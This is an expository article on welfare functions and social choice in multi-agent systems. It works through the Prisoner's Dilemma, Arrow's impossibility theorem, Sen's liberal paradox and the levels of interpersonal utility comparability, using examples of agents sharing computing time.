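# Individual payoffs and collective welfare in multi-agent systems: welfare functions, their trade-offs and the impossibility theorems

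## Agents, payoffs and what is good for the group

A multi-agent system is a set of decision-makers, or agents, that act in the same environment, so that what each one gets depends partly on what the others do. The agents may be people, companies, robots or computer programs. Examples include city traffic, an electricity market, a swarm of rescue drones, and a group of AI assistants that negotiate with one another for their owners. The agents usually have different goals, so few outcomes are best for all of them at once. Anyone who designs or regulates such a system has to decide what counts as a good result for the group.

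Welfare economics and social choice theory study how to combine individuals' interests into a judgment about what is good for the group. Their best-known theorems prove that some sets of attractive requirements cannot be satisfied together. Game theory studies what agents do when each pursues its own interest. Mechanism design, a branch of game theory, looks for rules under which self-interested agents produce good outcomes.

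### The basic terms

An agent is anything that makes a choice. Its strategy is its full plan for choosing. In a game that lasts one round, a strategy is an action or a set of probabilities over actions. In a longer game, it gives an instruction for every situation that might come up. The agents' strategies together produce an outcome, and each agent receives a payoff, or utility, which is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that agent. A payoff can include concern for others, so an agent that cares about its neighbours has a higher payoff when they do well.

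With several agents, each outcome has a list of payoffs, one per agent. The feasible set contains every list the agents could bring about. For two agents, we can plot this set with one agent's payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical.

An outcome is Pareto efficient when no other feasible outcome makes someone better off and nobody worse off. This is a weak requirement, since if every agent likes money, giving all of it to one of them is efficient, because any other division would leave that agent with less.

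A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. The definition covers only stability, so an equilibrium can be good or terrible for the agents.

A welfare function is a rule that combines all agents' utilities into one number, which a designer can use to rank outcomes for the group. (The economist Abram Bergson introduced the term in 1938.) The rule might add the utilities, take the smallest, or multiply them. The social optimum is the feasible outcome that a stated welfare function ranks highest, so it is undefined until someone picks a welfare function.

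### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard example of an equilibrium that is bad for everyone in it is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two researchers at the Rand Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story that made it famous, in which a prosecutor offers each of two prisoners, in separate cells, a deal for confessing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) tells this history and gives the general form. Each agent either cooperates (stays silent) or defects (confesses). An agent that defects alone gets the temptation payoff T, and the one it betrays gets the sucker's payoff S. Two cooperators get the reward R each, and two defectors get the punishment P each. Any numbers with T > R > P > S produce the dilemma. Take T = 4, R =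 3, P = 2 and S = 1, and write A's payoff first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

We can find the equilibria by holding one agent's choice fixed and comparing the other's payoffs. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. A therefore gains 1 by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Randomising does not help, since an agent that cooperates with probability one half gets half a point less on average than one that always defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium. It gives each agent 2, whereas mutual cooperation would give each 3. The equilibrium also has the lowest total payoff, at 4, compared with 5 when only one agent defects and 6 when both cooperate.

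In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) works through a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and concludes that a designer who asks only that the agents "reach equilibrium" has chosen the outcome with a total payoff of 2 over the one with a total of 6, probably without noticing.

The prisoner's dilemma also arises in ordinary exchange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it with two people, Bill and Rose, who each own a cap but would rather have the other's. If each values their own cap at 1, the other person's at 2, both caps at 3 and no cap at 0, adding 1 to every value gives the table above. Handing over a cap lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 2, so both gain from a swap, but each would do best to receive a cap and keep their own. Any market in which people exchange things needs some way to overcome this problem.

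Every outcome except mutual defection is Pareto efficient, including those in which only one agent defects. When A has 4 and B has 1, for example, moving to mutual cooperation would lower A's payoff to 3. The ordering T > R > P > S does not guarantee that mutual cooperation has the highest total payoff. For that, R must also be at least the average of T and S, as it is here (3 against 2.5). If T were 7, the game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a lone defection would yield a total of 8, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation. Two agents who tossed a coin to decide which of them defects would then expect 4 each, more than the 3 they would get from cooperating.

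### One hour of computing time

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents prefer mutual cooperation to the equilibrium, but agents often disagree about which outcome is better. Suppose agents A and B have to share one hour of computing time. A gets a share t, between 0 and 1, and has utility 4t. B gets the rest and has utility 1 − t. If A has the whole hour, the payoff list is (4, 0). If B has it, the list is (0, 1), and an even split gives (2, ½). Plotted on a graph, the possible lists form a straight line from (0, 1) to (4, 0).

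Of any two points on that line, the one with the larger t is better for A and worse for B. No split makes one agent better off without making the other worse off, so every split is Pareto efficient. The only waste would be to leave part of the hour idle. Efficiency therefore doesn't narrow the designer's choices, which still range from nothing for A to everything for A. To choose t, the designer has to decide how to weigh a gain for A against a loss for B. A welfare function specifies how to do this, and the choice of function matters because maximizing the sum, the minimum or the product of the two utilities gives a different t in each case.

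*Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 research agenda, sorts interactions by how far the agents' interests align. In pure common interest, whatever raises one agent's payoff raises the others'. In mixed-motive interactions, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, interests partly align. In pure conflict, such as splitting the hour, one agent's gain always goes with another's loss. According to the agenda, pure conflict is rare in the real world and almost impossible with three or more agents, because a third agent will usually give some pair a reason to cooperate. Splitting the hour is therefore an artificial example, but it is still useful. Most real allocation problems contain some waste that everybody would like to remove, and once it is gone, the remaining options look much like the line from (0, 1) to (4, 0).

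### Two questions

The two examples show the difference between asking which outcome is best for the group and asking whether self-interested agents will reach it. A scheduler can impose any split of the computing time, so the only difficulty is deciding which split is best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents agree that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection, but they still defect.

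*Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering* (2022), a tutorial for engineers, describes a similar pair of problems for the planner. Preference aggregation is the problem of finding the best outcome, given what everyone wants. Information elicitation is the problem of getting the agents to reveal truthfully what they want. Elicitation covers only part of the second question, though, because in the Prisoner's Dilemma all the payoffs are known and this does not stop either agent from defecting.

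Neither question arises when there is only one agent. The sum, the minimum and the product of a single number all equal that number. The Pareto efficient outcomes are the ones with the highest payoff, and the agent is in a Nash equilibrium when it does the best it can. Garrido-Merchán points out that reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, could therefore develop without a theory of fairness as long as it dealt with one agent at a time.

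A payoff that all agents share has nearly the same effect. If every agent receives the same payoff in every outcome, whatever is best for one is best for all, but the agents still have to coordinate. Suppose two drones both score 1 if they search different halves of a field and 0 if they search the same half. There are two perfect plans and no conflict of interest, but if each drone picks a half at random, they fail half the time.

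*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, calls failures of this sort "miscoordination" and failures among agents with different goals "conflict". It expects miscoordination to tend to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another. That seems plausible for the drones, but it would not help two prisoners who already understand each other perfectly. For the same reason, an AI agent that serves its own user faithfully does not prevent conflict when users want incompatible things.

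### What the designer controls

How much of the second question remains depends on the designer's powers. At one extreme, a planner chooses every agent's action, which leaves only the first question and the computing needed to answer it. Paccagnan (2018) explains in *Distributed control and game design* that engineers often cannot work this way because the systems are too large and spread out, and the information is too plentiful or too private for one centre to collect.

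In a second situation the agents act on their own, but the designer sets their objectives. Paccagnan's example is a swarm of drones on a rescue mission. A drone has no prior wishes, so the designer can give it any payoff function, and tries to choose payoffs that lead the drones to do well as a group when each maximises its own. The purpose of the mission determines what counts as good for the group, and the payoffs are tools for achieving it, not measures of how well off each drone is.

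A designer can often do better than the natural choice of giving every agent the group's objective as its own payoff. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden, 2018) showed that, for a broad class of problems in which agents choose among resources, other payoffs can guarantee a better worst equilibrium. Even agents with identical goals can get stuck at an outcome that none of them can improve alone, although two of them moving together could.

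In the third and hardest situation, the agents have their own objectives. Private owners of self-driving cars each want to arrive quickly. Ride-hailing drivers wait where the fares are best, while the company wants cars available all over the city. Paccagnan notes that in such cases the agents need a reason to follow the decision rules, even if the rules are good. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) points out that the designer controls neither what the agents know nor what they do, and can only set the rules of the game. One part of those rules picks an outcome based on what the agents report, and the other pays or charges them.

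The problem of dividing the hour of computing time could arise in any of these forms. A central scheduler that knows both utilities sets t. If the designer wrote both A and B, the designer can decide what each program asks for. If A and B belong to different companies, only A's owner may know that A's utility is 4t, and might well report it as 8t.

### Beyond efficiency and the sum

*Welfare Engineering in Multiagent Systems* (Endriss and Maudet, 2003) observed that only Pareto efficiency and the sum of utilities had found broad use in multi-agent systems research, and urged the field to borrow more from welfare economics. It argued that the right measure depends on the application. When several owners have paid for an observation satellite together, each is entitled to a fair share of its time, so it makes sense to judge an allocation by the agent who does worst. Programs trading on the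 internet have no such entitlement, and there efficiency may be all a designer should promise. Someone who assigns several agents to the same task and needs only one to succeed could even judge the system by its best-off agent, though this would be an odd standard for a human society.

To choose among such standards, they adapted a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls. They asked what principles you would want an artificial society to run on before you sent a software agent into it to negotiate for you. Two years later, in *Multiagent Resource Allocation and Welfare Engineering*, Endriss and Maudet described Pareto optimality as a "minimalistic" measure and proposed that designers choose, or if necessary invent, a welfare ordering to suit each application.

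They also took up the second question by looking for simple rules that agents could apply to one trade at a time. Under one such rule, agents accept a trade only if it hurts nobody and helps at least one of them. Endriss and Maudet reported that any series of such trades eventually ends in a Pareto efficient allocation, although some of the trades may have to involve many agents and many items at once. The rule does not reliably lead to the highest sum. If the owner of an item values it less than someone else does, handing it over would raise the sum, but the owner will refuse without compensation. In the example of the hour of computing time, every split is already efficient, so A and B never find a trade that both accept. They stay at the split they started from, even if one of them started with the whole hour.

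## Combining rankings: Arrow's theorem and Sen's liberal paradox

A welfare function requires a utility number for each agent, and designers often lack those numbers. A and B may reveal which split of the hour they prefer, but A would make the same choices if its utility were 8t instead of 4t. Rankings are easier to obtain, since an agent reveals one whenever it votes or picks between options. Much of social choice theory is about what a designer can do with rankings alone.

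### The majority cycle

Suppose a third agent, C, joins A and B, and there are three proposals for dividing the hour of computing time:

| | A's minutes | B's minutes | C's minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| **y** | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| **z** | 0 | 40 | 20 |

Each agent wants as many minutes as it can get. A therefore ranks the proposals x, y, z, while B ranks them z, x, y and C ranks them y, z, x. If they vote on two proposals at a time, x beats y with the votes of A and B, y beats z with the votes of A and C, and z beats x with the votes of B and C. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each agent's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

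In a cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. If the first vote is between x and y, x wins and then loses to z, so z is the final winner. If the first vote is between y and z, the final winner is x, and if it is between z and x, the final winner is y.

Three agents can strictly rank three options in 216 combinations, 12 of which produce a cycle. If all combinations are equally likely, the share with cycles rises as agents and options are added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that even small systematic departures from equal likelihood can make cycles much rarer. Cycles are still a problem when three agents vote on how to divide a resource, because for any division there are two agents who can outvote the third and split its share between them.

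### Arrow's theorem

The cycle might be a defect of majority voting that a better rule would avoid. Kenneth Arrow, then a graduate student in economics, approached the question from the other end. He listed properties that a good rule should have and asked which rules have them all. His rules take a list of rankings, one per agent, and return a ranking for the group. (Arrow called such a rule a "social welfare function", but it works on rankings, whereas the welfare functions defined earlier work on utilities.)

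The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their now standard form:

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule returns an answer for every possible list of rankings, including rankings with ties. For three agents and three options there are 2,197 such lists.
2. Ordering: the group ranking is complete, so it compares every pair of options, if only to call them tied. It is also transitive, so whenever x ranks no lower than y and y ranks no lower than z, x ranks no lower than z.
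3. Pareto: if every agent strictly prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x above y.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of x against y depends only on how each agent ranks x against y. If no agent changes its mind about that pair, the group's ranking of the pair stays the same, whatever happens to the agents' views of z.
5. No dictator: there is no agent whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.

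Arrow proved that with three or more options, and a finite number of agents (at least two), no rule satisfies all five conditions.

Majority voting satisfies all five conditions when there are only two options. With three or more, its rankings can form a cycle, which violates the ordering condition, but it still satisfies the other four. Arrow called the conditions "value judgments" and did not regard them as self-evident, so a designer is free to reject one.

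### Why the conditions produce a dictator

The proof assumes the first four conditions and shows that there must be a dictator. Both *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) and *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) do this with decisive coalitions. A coalition is decisive if, whenever all its members strictly prefer one option to another, the group ranking does too, whatever the other agents prefer. By the Pareto condition, all the agents together form a decisive coalition. The proof then finds smaller and smaller decisive coalitions until one has a single member, who is a dictator.

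We first show that a coalition's power over one pair of options spreads to all pairs. Suppose a coalition gets x ranked above y even when everyone outside it prefers y to x. Now suppose the members rank x above y and y above z, while the outsiders rank y above both x and z. The group ranks x above y because of the coalition's power, and y above z because everyone agrees, so by transitivity it ranks x above z. The outsiders could have ranked x and z either way, and by independence the group's ranking of x and z depends only on how the agents rank those two options. The coalition therefore gets x above z whatever the outsiders think. A similar argument, with an option w placed above x, shows that the coalition also gets w above y. Repeating these two steps covers every pair.

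Now take any decisive coalition with at least two members and split it into two parts, Red and Blue. Suppose the agents have these rankings, which are the ones from the majority cycle:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | x | y | z |
| **Blue** | y | z | x |
| **Everyone else** | z | x | y |

Red and Blue both prefer y to z, and together they are decisive, so the group ranking puts y above z. If it also puts x above z, Red has prevailed over everybody else, since they all prefer z to x. Otherwise, it puts z at least as high as x, and since y is above z, y is also above x. Blue has then prevailed over everybody else, since they all prefer x to y. Either Red or Blue therefore has power over one pair, and we have just seen that such power extends to every pair, so one of them is a smaller decisive coalition.

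We can keep splitting the smaller coalition in the same way until one agent is left, and that agent is a dictator. This step needs a finite number of agents, because with infinitely many the splitting might never end.

*Arrow's Impossibility Theorem Without Unanimity* (2009) uses a different approach, based on pivotal voters. A voter is pivotal for a pair of options if changing only that voter's ranking of the pair can change the group's. If the same voter is the only pivotal one for every pair on which votes matter, the group ranking depends on that voter alone.

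### What it costs to drop a condition

A designer who works with rankings has to give up at least one of the five conditions, and some are much less harmful to give up than others.

Unrestricted domain is unnecessary if the designer knows something about the agents' preferences in advance. The best-known case is single-peaked preferences, in which the options lie along a line and each agent likes an option less the further it is from that agent's favourite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three bears choosing the temperature of their porridge. Papa prefers hot, then warm, then cold; Mama prefers cold, then warm, then hot; and Baby prefers warm, then hot, then cold. Warm beats both hot and cold by two votes to one, and hot beats cold, so there is no cycle.

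Duncan Black proved in 1948 that this always works for an odd number of voters, and that the median voter's favourite wins. Anything colder than that favourite loses to it, because the median voter and everyone with a hotter favourite vote against the colder option. The same argument rules out anything hotter. With an even number of voters, ties can spoil the group ranking, but adding an imaginary voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking fixes the problem.

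Temperatures, tax rates and budgets often fit on a line, but the cycle shows that divisions of an hour among three agents do not. Advance knowledge can still help with such divisions. If the designer is certain that every agent wants only more minutes for itself, only one list of rankings can arise. Independence restricts how a rule behaves across different lists, so it doesn't constrain the rule when there is only one. The designer could then rank divisions by their smallest share, which would put 20 minutes each above x, y and z.

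The ordering condition requires the group ranking to be complete and transitive, and a designer could weaken either requirement. Without completeness, a rule could rank x above y only when every agent strictly prefers x. This never produces a cycle, but it leaves many pairs unranked, including every pair among the three proposals. The designer could instead keep the ranking complete and require transitivity only for strict preferences, so that x may tie with y and y with z while x is still above z. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that if such a rule meets the other conditions apart from no dictator, it creates an oligarchy, which is a set of agents who get their way when they agree and who each have a veto when they don't. A dictator is an oligarchy with one member. If all the agents belong to the oligarchy, nobody is privileged, but the rule ties any options on which the agents disagree, including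 the three proposals.

Dropping the Pareto condition gains very little. It allows a fixed ranking that ignores everybody, or a rule that always reverses one particular agent's preferences. Unanimity does deserve less respect in some cases, such as when two men both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. But this is a reason to distrust agreement that rests on contradictory beliefs, hardly to ignore agreement in general.

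A dictatorship is consistent and easy to run. It may be appropriate when one owner has deployed all the agents, but not for dividing a machine among companies that have each paid for it. Arrow's definition also covers some harmless cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, a committee member who always adopts the preferences of whoever sits next to him. On a committee of three that votes by majority, Zelig and his neighbour always outvote the third member, so Zelig is a dictator in Arrow's sense even though he only copies his neighbour.

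Most practical voting rules drop independence. One example is the Borda count, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda. With k options, each agent gives k points to its favourite, k − 1 to the next, and so on down to 1 for the last. The group ranks the options by total points. Each of the three proposals for the hour gets 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 points, so they tie under the Borda count, whereas majority voting produces a cycle. The tie seems sensible, since nothing in the rankings favours one proposal over another.

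To see how the Borda count violates independence, suppose one agent ranks four options p, q, r, s and two others rank them q, p, r, s. Then q has 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 points and p has 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. If the first agent now moves q to the bottom of its list, q falls to 9 and p comes out ahead. The group's ranking of p and q has reversed, even though every agent still ranks those two in the same order as before. The example also shows how an agent could gain by misreporting its ranking. Borda reportedly replied to that complaint that he had designed the scheme for honest people.

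There are good reasons to want some of the information that independence excludes. The political scientist Gerry Mackie pointed out that in the 2000 US presidential election, independence would make voters' opinions of Ralph Nader irrelevant to whether the public preferred Al Gore or George W. Bush, even though Nader was on the ballot.

The economist Marc Fleurbaey gave an example in which Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. To find out whether either envies the other, we have to ask whether each would prefer to swap baskets. Suppose the designer is considering whether Bob should give Ann an apple and an orange. Under independence, the designer cannot use the agents' views about swapping baskets, because the only options being compared are this transfer and the present division. A designer who cares about envy therefore has a reason to reject independence,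 apart from Arrow's theorem.

These escapes all use rankings, but a designer could instead ask agents to grade each option as good, acceptable or poor. With an odd number of agents, the designer could then rank options by their median grade. An option's median depends only on its own grades, so this rule satisfies a version of independence, along with the other conditions. However, it relies on agents meaning the same thing by "good". If each agent can set its own thresholds, the grades contain no more information than rankings, and a theorem similar to Arrow's applies. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem did not cover voting by grades.

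Replacing rankings with utilities is not enough by itself, because the impossibility remains unless the designer can also compare one agent's utilities with another's.

Arrow's theorem means that a designer who has only rankings must choose which of Arrow's conditions to give up. Some political scientists, following William Riker, have taken it to show that the "will of the people" is an incoherent idea. That seems too strong, because many reasonable rules are available once we relax independence or gather more information than rankings.

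### Sen's liberal paradox

The economist Amartya Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that the Pareto condition, which looks the hardest of the five to dispute, conflicts with even a very small amount of individual freedom. His liberal condition lets at least two agents each decide how the group ranks at least one pair of options, whatever the others think. Each pair concerns a private matter, such as whether the agent sleeps on their left or right side.

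Sen also weakened Arrow's requirement that the group ranking be transitive, asking only that its strict preferences never form a cycle. Even so, no rule satisfies this weaker requirement together with unrestricted domain, the Pareto condition and the liberal condition.

Sen's example has two people, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Their rankings are:

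| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lewd** | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |
| **Prude** | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

Whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does is Lewd's business, so the group must rank "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads", as Lewd does. Whether Prude reads it or nobody does is Prude's business, so the group must rank "nobody reads" above "Prude reads", as Prude does. But both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by the Pareto condition the group must too. These rankings form a cycle, so every option has another above it.

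The theorem applies beyond this example of two readers. Suppose one agent has the final say over a and b, and another over c and d, where all four options are different. Let the first agent prefer a to b and the second prefer c to d, while everyone prefers b to c and d to a. The group then has to rank a above b, b above c, c above d and d above a. A shorter version of the argument works if the two pairs overlap.

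Lewd and Prude are in fact playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. To see this, give each of them a copy of the book, which adds a fourth outcome in which both read. Lewd likes that outcome best and Prude likes it least. If we number each person's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and write Lewd's number first, we get:

| | Prude reads | Prude does not read |
|---|---|---|
| **Lewd does not read** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
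| **Lewd reads** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

These payoffs are the same as in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma. Here, Lewd defects by reading and Prude defects by not reading. When each does what they prefer, the payoffs are (2, 2).

A planner who controlled both agents could end a Prisoner's Dilemma by imposing cooperation, but Sen's paradox would remain. The planner still could not rank the outcomes without overriding either a private choice or a unanimous preference.

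### Whose preferences should count?

One response is that the paradox arises from meddlesome preferences. Lewd and Prude each care more about what the other reads than about what they read themselves. If agents cared only about their own private matters, the paradox would not arise. Sen suggested that liberty may ultimately depend less on rules for collective choice than on people learning to respect one another's personal choices. That may be good advice for a society, but a designer whose rule has to work for any users cannot assume they will have this respect.

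Saari and Petron (2019) read Sen's cycles as a sign that agents are imposing "strong negative externalities", or serious harm, on others. In the table, Lewd's decision to read moves the outcome up one place in Lewd's ranking and down two in Prude's. One of their solutions is to let an agent decide a matter only when the decision does no such harm.

Under this approach, a right could disappear whenever somebody dislikes its use. Sen's critics Hillinger and Lapham had already defended a more extreme version, in which liberalism has no general presumption in favour of free choice when the choice affects other people's welfare. Sen (1971), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal: Reply*, answered that this kind of liberalism requires nothing beyond the Pareto condition. It would protect someone's freedom to read a book only while nobody objected, although a right matters most when somebody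 does. Saari and Petron's proposal is less vulnerable to this answer because a right can survive mild objections, but it would still take the decision away from both Lewd and Prude.

### Rights that agents can waive

Gibbard proposed in 1974 that agents should be able to waive their rights when using them would backfire. Prude has the right to put "nobody reads" above "Prude reads". But if he uses it, Lewd can use his own right to move the group from "nobody reads" to "Lewd reads", which Prude likes even less than reading the book himself. Prude therefore does better to waive his right. This removes the cycle and puts "Prude reads" on top, which both agents prefer to "Lewd reads".

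This is attractive when agents can make binding agreements. In the version with two copies, Prude could promise to read if Lewd promises not to. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so each would be tempted to cheat. Enforcing the agreement would require someone to check what they read in private, which a liberal might well consider worse than the inefficiency.

Sen's solution breaks the cycle at a different point. *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* (Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2003) explains that it requires a liberal individual, who wants a preference to count only if it is compatible with other people's preferences about their own protected matters. If Lewd were liberal in this sense, he would still like Prude to read the book, but he would not want the group to act on that wish. The unanimous preference for "Prude reads" over "Lewd reads" would then not count. Lewd would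 read the book, Prude wouldn't, and both would keep their rights. Gibbard's solution gives the two people what they both prefer, while Sen's protects their private choices. Which is better depends on whether a preference about someone else's reading should count, and we can't determine that from the rankings alone.

### Rights as permitted actions

Other critics objected to how Sen had defined a right. Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that rights do not determine how society ranks outcomes. People exercise their rights, which fixes some features of the world, and any collective choice is then among the remaining possibilities. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura formalized this idea in 1992 by defining a right as a set of actions that an agent may take in a game. Under this definition, Lewd's right to read or not to read implies nothing about which outcome is better for the group.

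A simple example shows the appeal of this definition. Suppose two people each choose a red or a blue shirt. One wants to match and the other wants to differ. If the group ranking always had to follow each person's preference about their own shirt, it would go in a circle even without the Pareto condition, because at every combination one of them would rather change. Yet both people are still free to choose their own shirts, so nobody's rights are violated, even though one of them will be disappointed with the result.

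Sen replied in 1992 that somebody still has to decide which actions to permit. "We must not be too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'", he wrote, since everything depends on their content and rationale. The decision is easy for shirts, but harder in an example from Gotoh and colleagues, where a smoker and a non-smoker share a public place. We could let the smoker light up freely, or let the non-smoker refuse permission. Both rules give valid games, and choosing between them means deciding whether a claim to smoke outweighs a claim to clean air. Sen argued that this choice brings back the question about outcomes.

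The conflict with the Pareto condition also returns. Gotoh and colleagues note that the critics who redefined rights as permitted actions never claimed to have removed it, and that researchers later found several versions of Sen's result for such rights. In the game between Lewd and Prude, for example, both are free to read or not and nobody interferes with them, yet the only Nash equilibrium is an outcome that both consider worse than another they could have reached.

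## When one agent's utility can be compared with another's

Suppose B's owner starts recording B's utility in units a tenth of the size, so that its share of the computing hour gives it a utility of 10(1 − t) instead of 1 − t. B makes the same choices as before, and no split has become better or worse for it. Yet a scheduler who maximises the sum of utilities would now take the whole hour from A and give it to B, because the sum has changed from 4t + (1 − t) = 1 + 3t, which is largest at t = 1, to 4t + 10(1 − t) = 10 − 6t, which is largest at t = 0.

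The table shows the share t for A that maximizes each of three welfare functions, first with the original utilities and then after three changes to them. None of the changes alters how either agent ranks the splits.

| A's utility and B's utility | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4t and 1 − t (original) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 4t and 10(1 − t) | 0 | 5/7 | 0.5 |
| 4t and (1 − t) + 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
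| √(4t) and √(1 − t) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Suppose A gets a share t of a resource, with utility 4t, and B gets the rest, with utility 1 − t. The smaller utility is largest when the two are equal, at t = 0.2. Multiplying B's utility by 10 moves this best split to t = 5/7. The product of the utilities, 4t(1 − t), is largest at t = 1/2, and multiplying B's utility by 10 doesn't change that split. But adding 1 to B's utility moves it to t = 1, where B gets nothing. Before choosing one of these welfare functions, a designer needs to know which features of the utility numbers are meaningful and which are arbitrary.

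### Comparability as invariance

If two lists of utilities contain the same information, the group ranking should be the same for both. Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, compares a ranking that depends on the unit of well-being to being willing to run a distance in miles but not the same distance in kilometres. Sen turned this principle into a method in 1970. The designer decides which rescalings of the utilities leave the information unchanged, then accepts only rules that give the same ranking under all of them. The less we can compare agents' utilities with one another, the more rescalings must leave the ranking unchanged.

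Four levels of comparability matter most here. Write uᵢ for agent i's utility, and let every multiplier a be positive.

- Ordinal levels: we may replace every uᵢ by φ(uᵢ), where φ is any increasing function, the same for all agents. A nurse may know which of two patients is worse off without knowing by how much.
- Cardinal without comparison: we may replace uᵢ by aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, with a different aᵢ and bᵢ for each agent. Imagine two rooms whose thermometers have different, unlabelled scales. We can tell that one room warmed twice as much in the morning as in the afternoon, but we can't tell which room is hotter or which warmed more.
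- Cardinal with comparable units: we may replace uᵢ by auᵢ + bᵢ, so the multiplier is common but the constants can differ. If two firms publish their profits in dollars but keep their existing wealth secret, we know which gained more this year but not which is richer.
- Cardinal with full comparison: we may replace uᵢ by auᵢ + b, with the same a and b for everyone. Two Celsius thermometers let us compare both the temperatures of the rooms and the changes.

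Multiplying only B's utility by 10 preserves the information at the second level but at no other. Adding 1 to only B's utility preserves it at the second level and at the level where units are comparable. Taking the square root of both utilities preserves who is worse off but changes the relative sizes of gains, so only the ordinal level allows it.

### Why intensities are not enough

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that use rankings. Cardinal utilities contain more, such as the fact that an agent's preference for x over y is three times as strong as its preference for y over z. Sen proved that this extra information does not remove the impossibility if we cannot compare it between agents. With at least three options, the only rules that satisfy unrestricted domain, ordering, Pareto and independence are still dictatorships. (Independence now means that the group's ranking of x and y depends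 only on the agents' utilities for x and y.)

To see why, suppose B's utilities for x and y are 3 and 5. Halving them and adding 8.5 turns them into 10 and 11. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) show in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that we can always find a multiplier and a constant that turn two numbers into any other two in the same order. The group ranking must stay the same under all these rescalings, so the only thing about B that can affect it is which option B prefers, and Arrow's rankings already contain that information. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) point out in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* that comparing the sizes of two gains takes at least three measurements, whereas independence allows only two. Sen, quoted in Baccelli's *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2022), concluded that cardinality alone does not seem to avoid Arrow's impossibility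 result.

### What each level permits

Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, collected the classic results of the economist Kevin Roberts and of d'Aspremont and Gevers into a guide for engineers. Their guide uses costs, which a designer minimises. In terms of utilities, which a designer maximises, the permitted functions are:

| Level | Value of outcome x for the group | Conditions besides Pareto |
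|---|---|---|
| Ordinal levels | the smallest uᵢ(x) | independence, anonymity, an equity condition |
| Cardinal without comparison | the product of [uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(x₀)]^cᵢ | a benchmark x₀, a weaker form of independence |
| Cardinal with comparable units | the sum of cᵢuᵢ(x) | independence |
| Cardinal with full comparison | m(x) + g(u₁(x) − m(x), …, uₙ(x) − m(x)) | independence |

Here m(x) is the mean utility, and g is a term for the spread that doubles when every agent's distance from the mean doubles. The weights cᵢ cannot be negative, and they are equal under anonymity, which requires that swapping the agents' names makes no difference. All four results also assume unrestricted domain and require that a tiny change in utilities never overturns a strict group preference.

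Ranking outcomes by the minimum utility needs the most additional support. Suppose agents A and B have utilities (1, 10) in one outcome and (2, 3) in another. If only the order of these numbers is meaningful, we can shrink or stretch the gap between 3 and 10 as much as we like without changing the group ranking, provided the numbers stay in order. The ranking therefore cannot depend on whether A's gain is bigger than B's loss. It could favour the worse-off agent in every such conflict, or equally the better-off one. Blackorby and Bossert report that, with anonymity, the permitted rules follow the utility at one fixed rank, which may be the lowest, the median or the highest.

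Comparing utility levels between agents would, on its own, justify maximising the utility of the best-off agent just as well as that of the worst-off. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, explains that we get the rule of maximising the minimum utility by adding an equity condition, which requires agents with lower utility to count at least as much as those with higher utility. Shilov and colleagues mention an equity condition only in a footnote.

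Comparable units lead to the sum of utilities for a different reason. Take the outcomes (5, 1) and (2, 4), which have the same total. Adding a separate constant to each agent's utilities doesn't change the ranking, so we can subtract 2 from A's and 1 from B's. This gives (3, 0) and (0, 3), which differ only in who has the 3. They tie by anonymity, so the original outcomes tie too. The same steps work for any two outcomes with equal totals. If one total is larger, the Pareto condition ranks that outcome higher.

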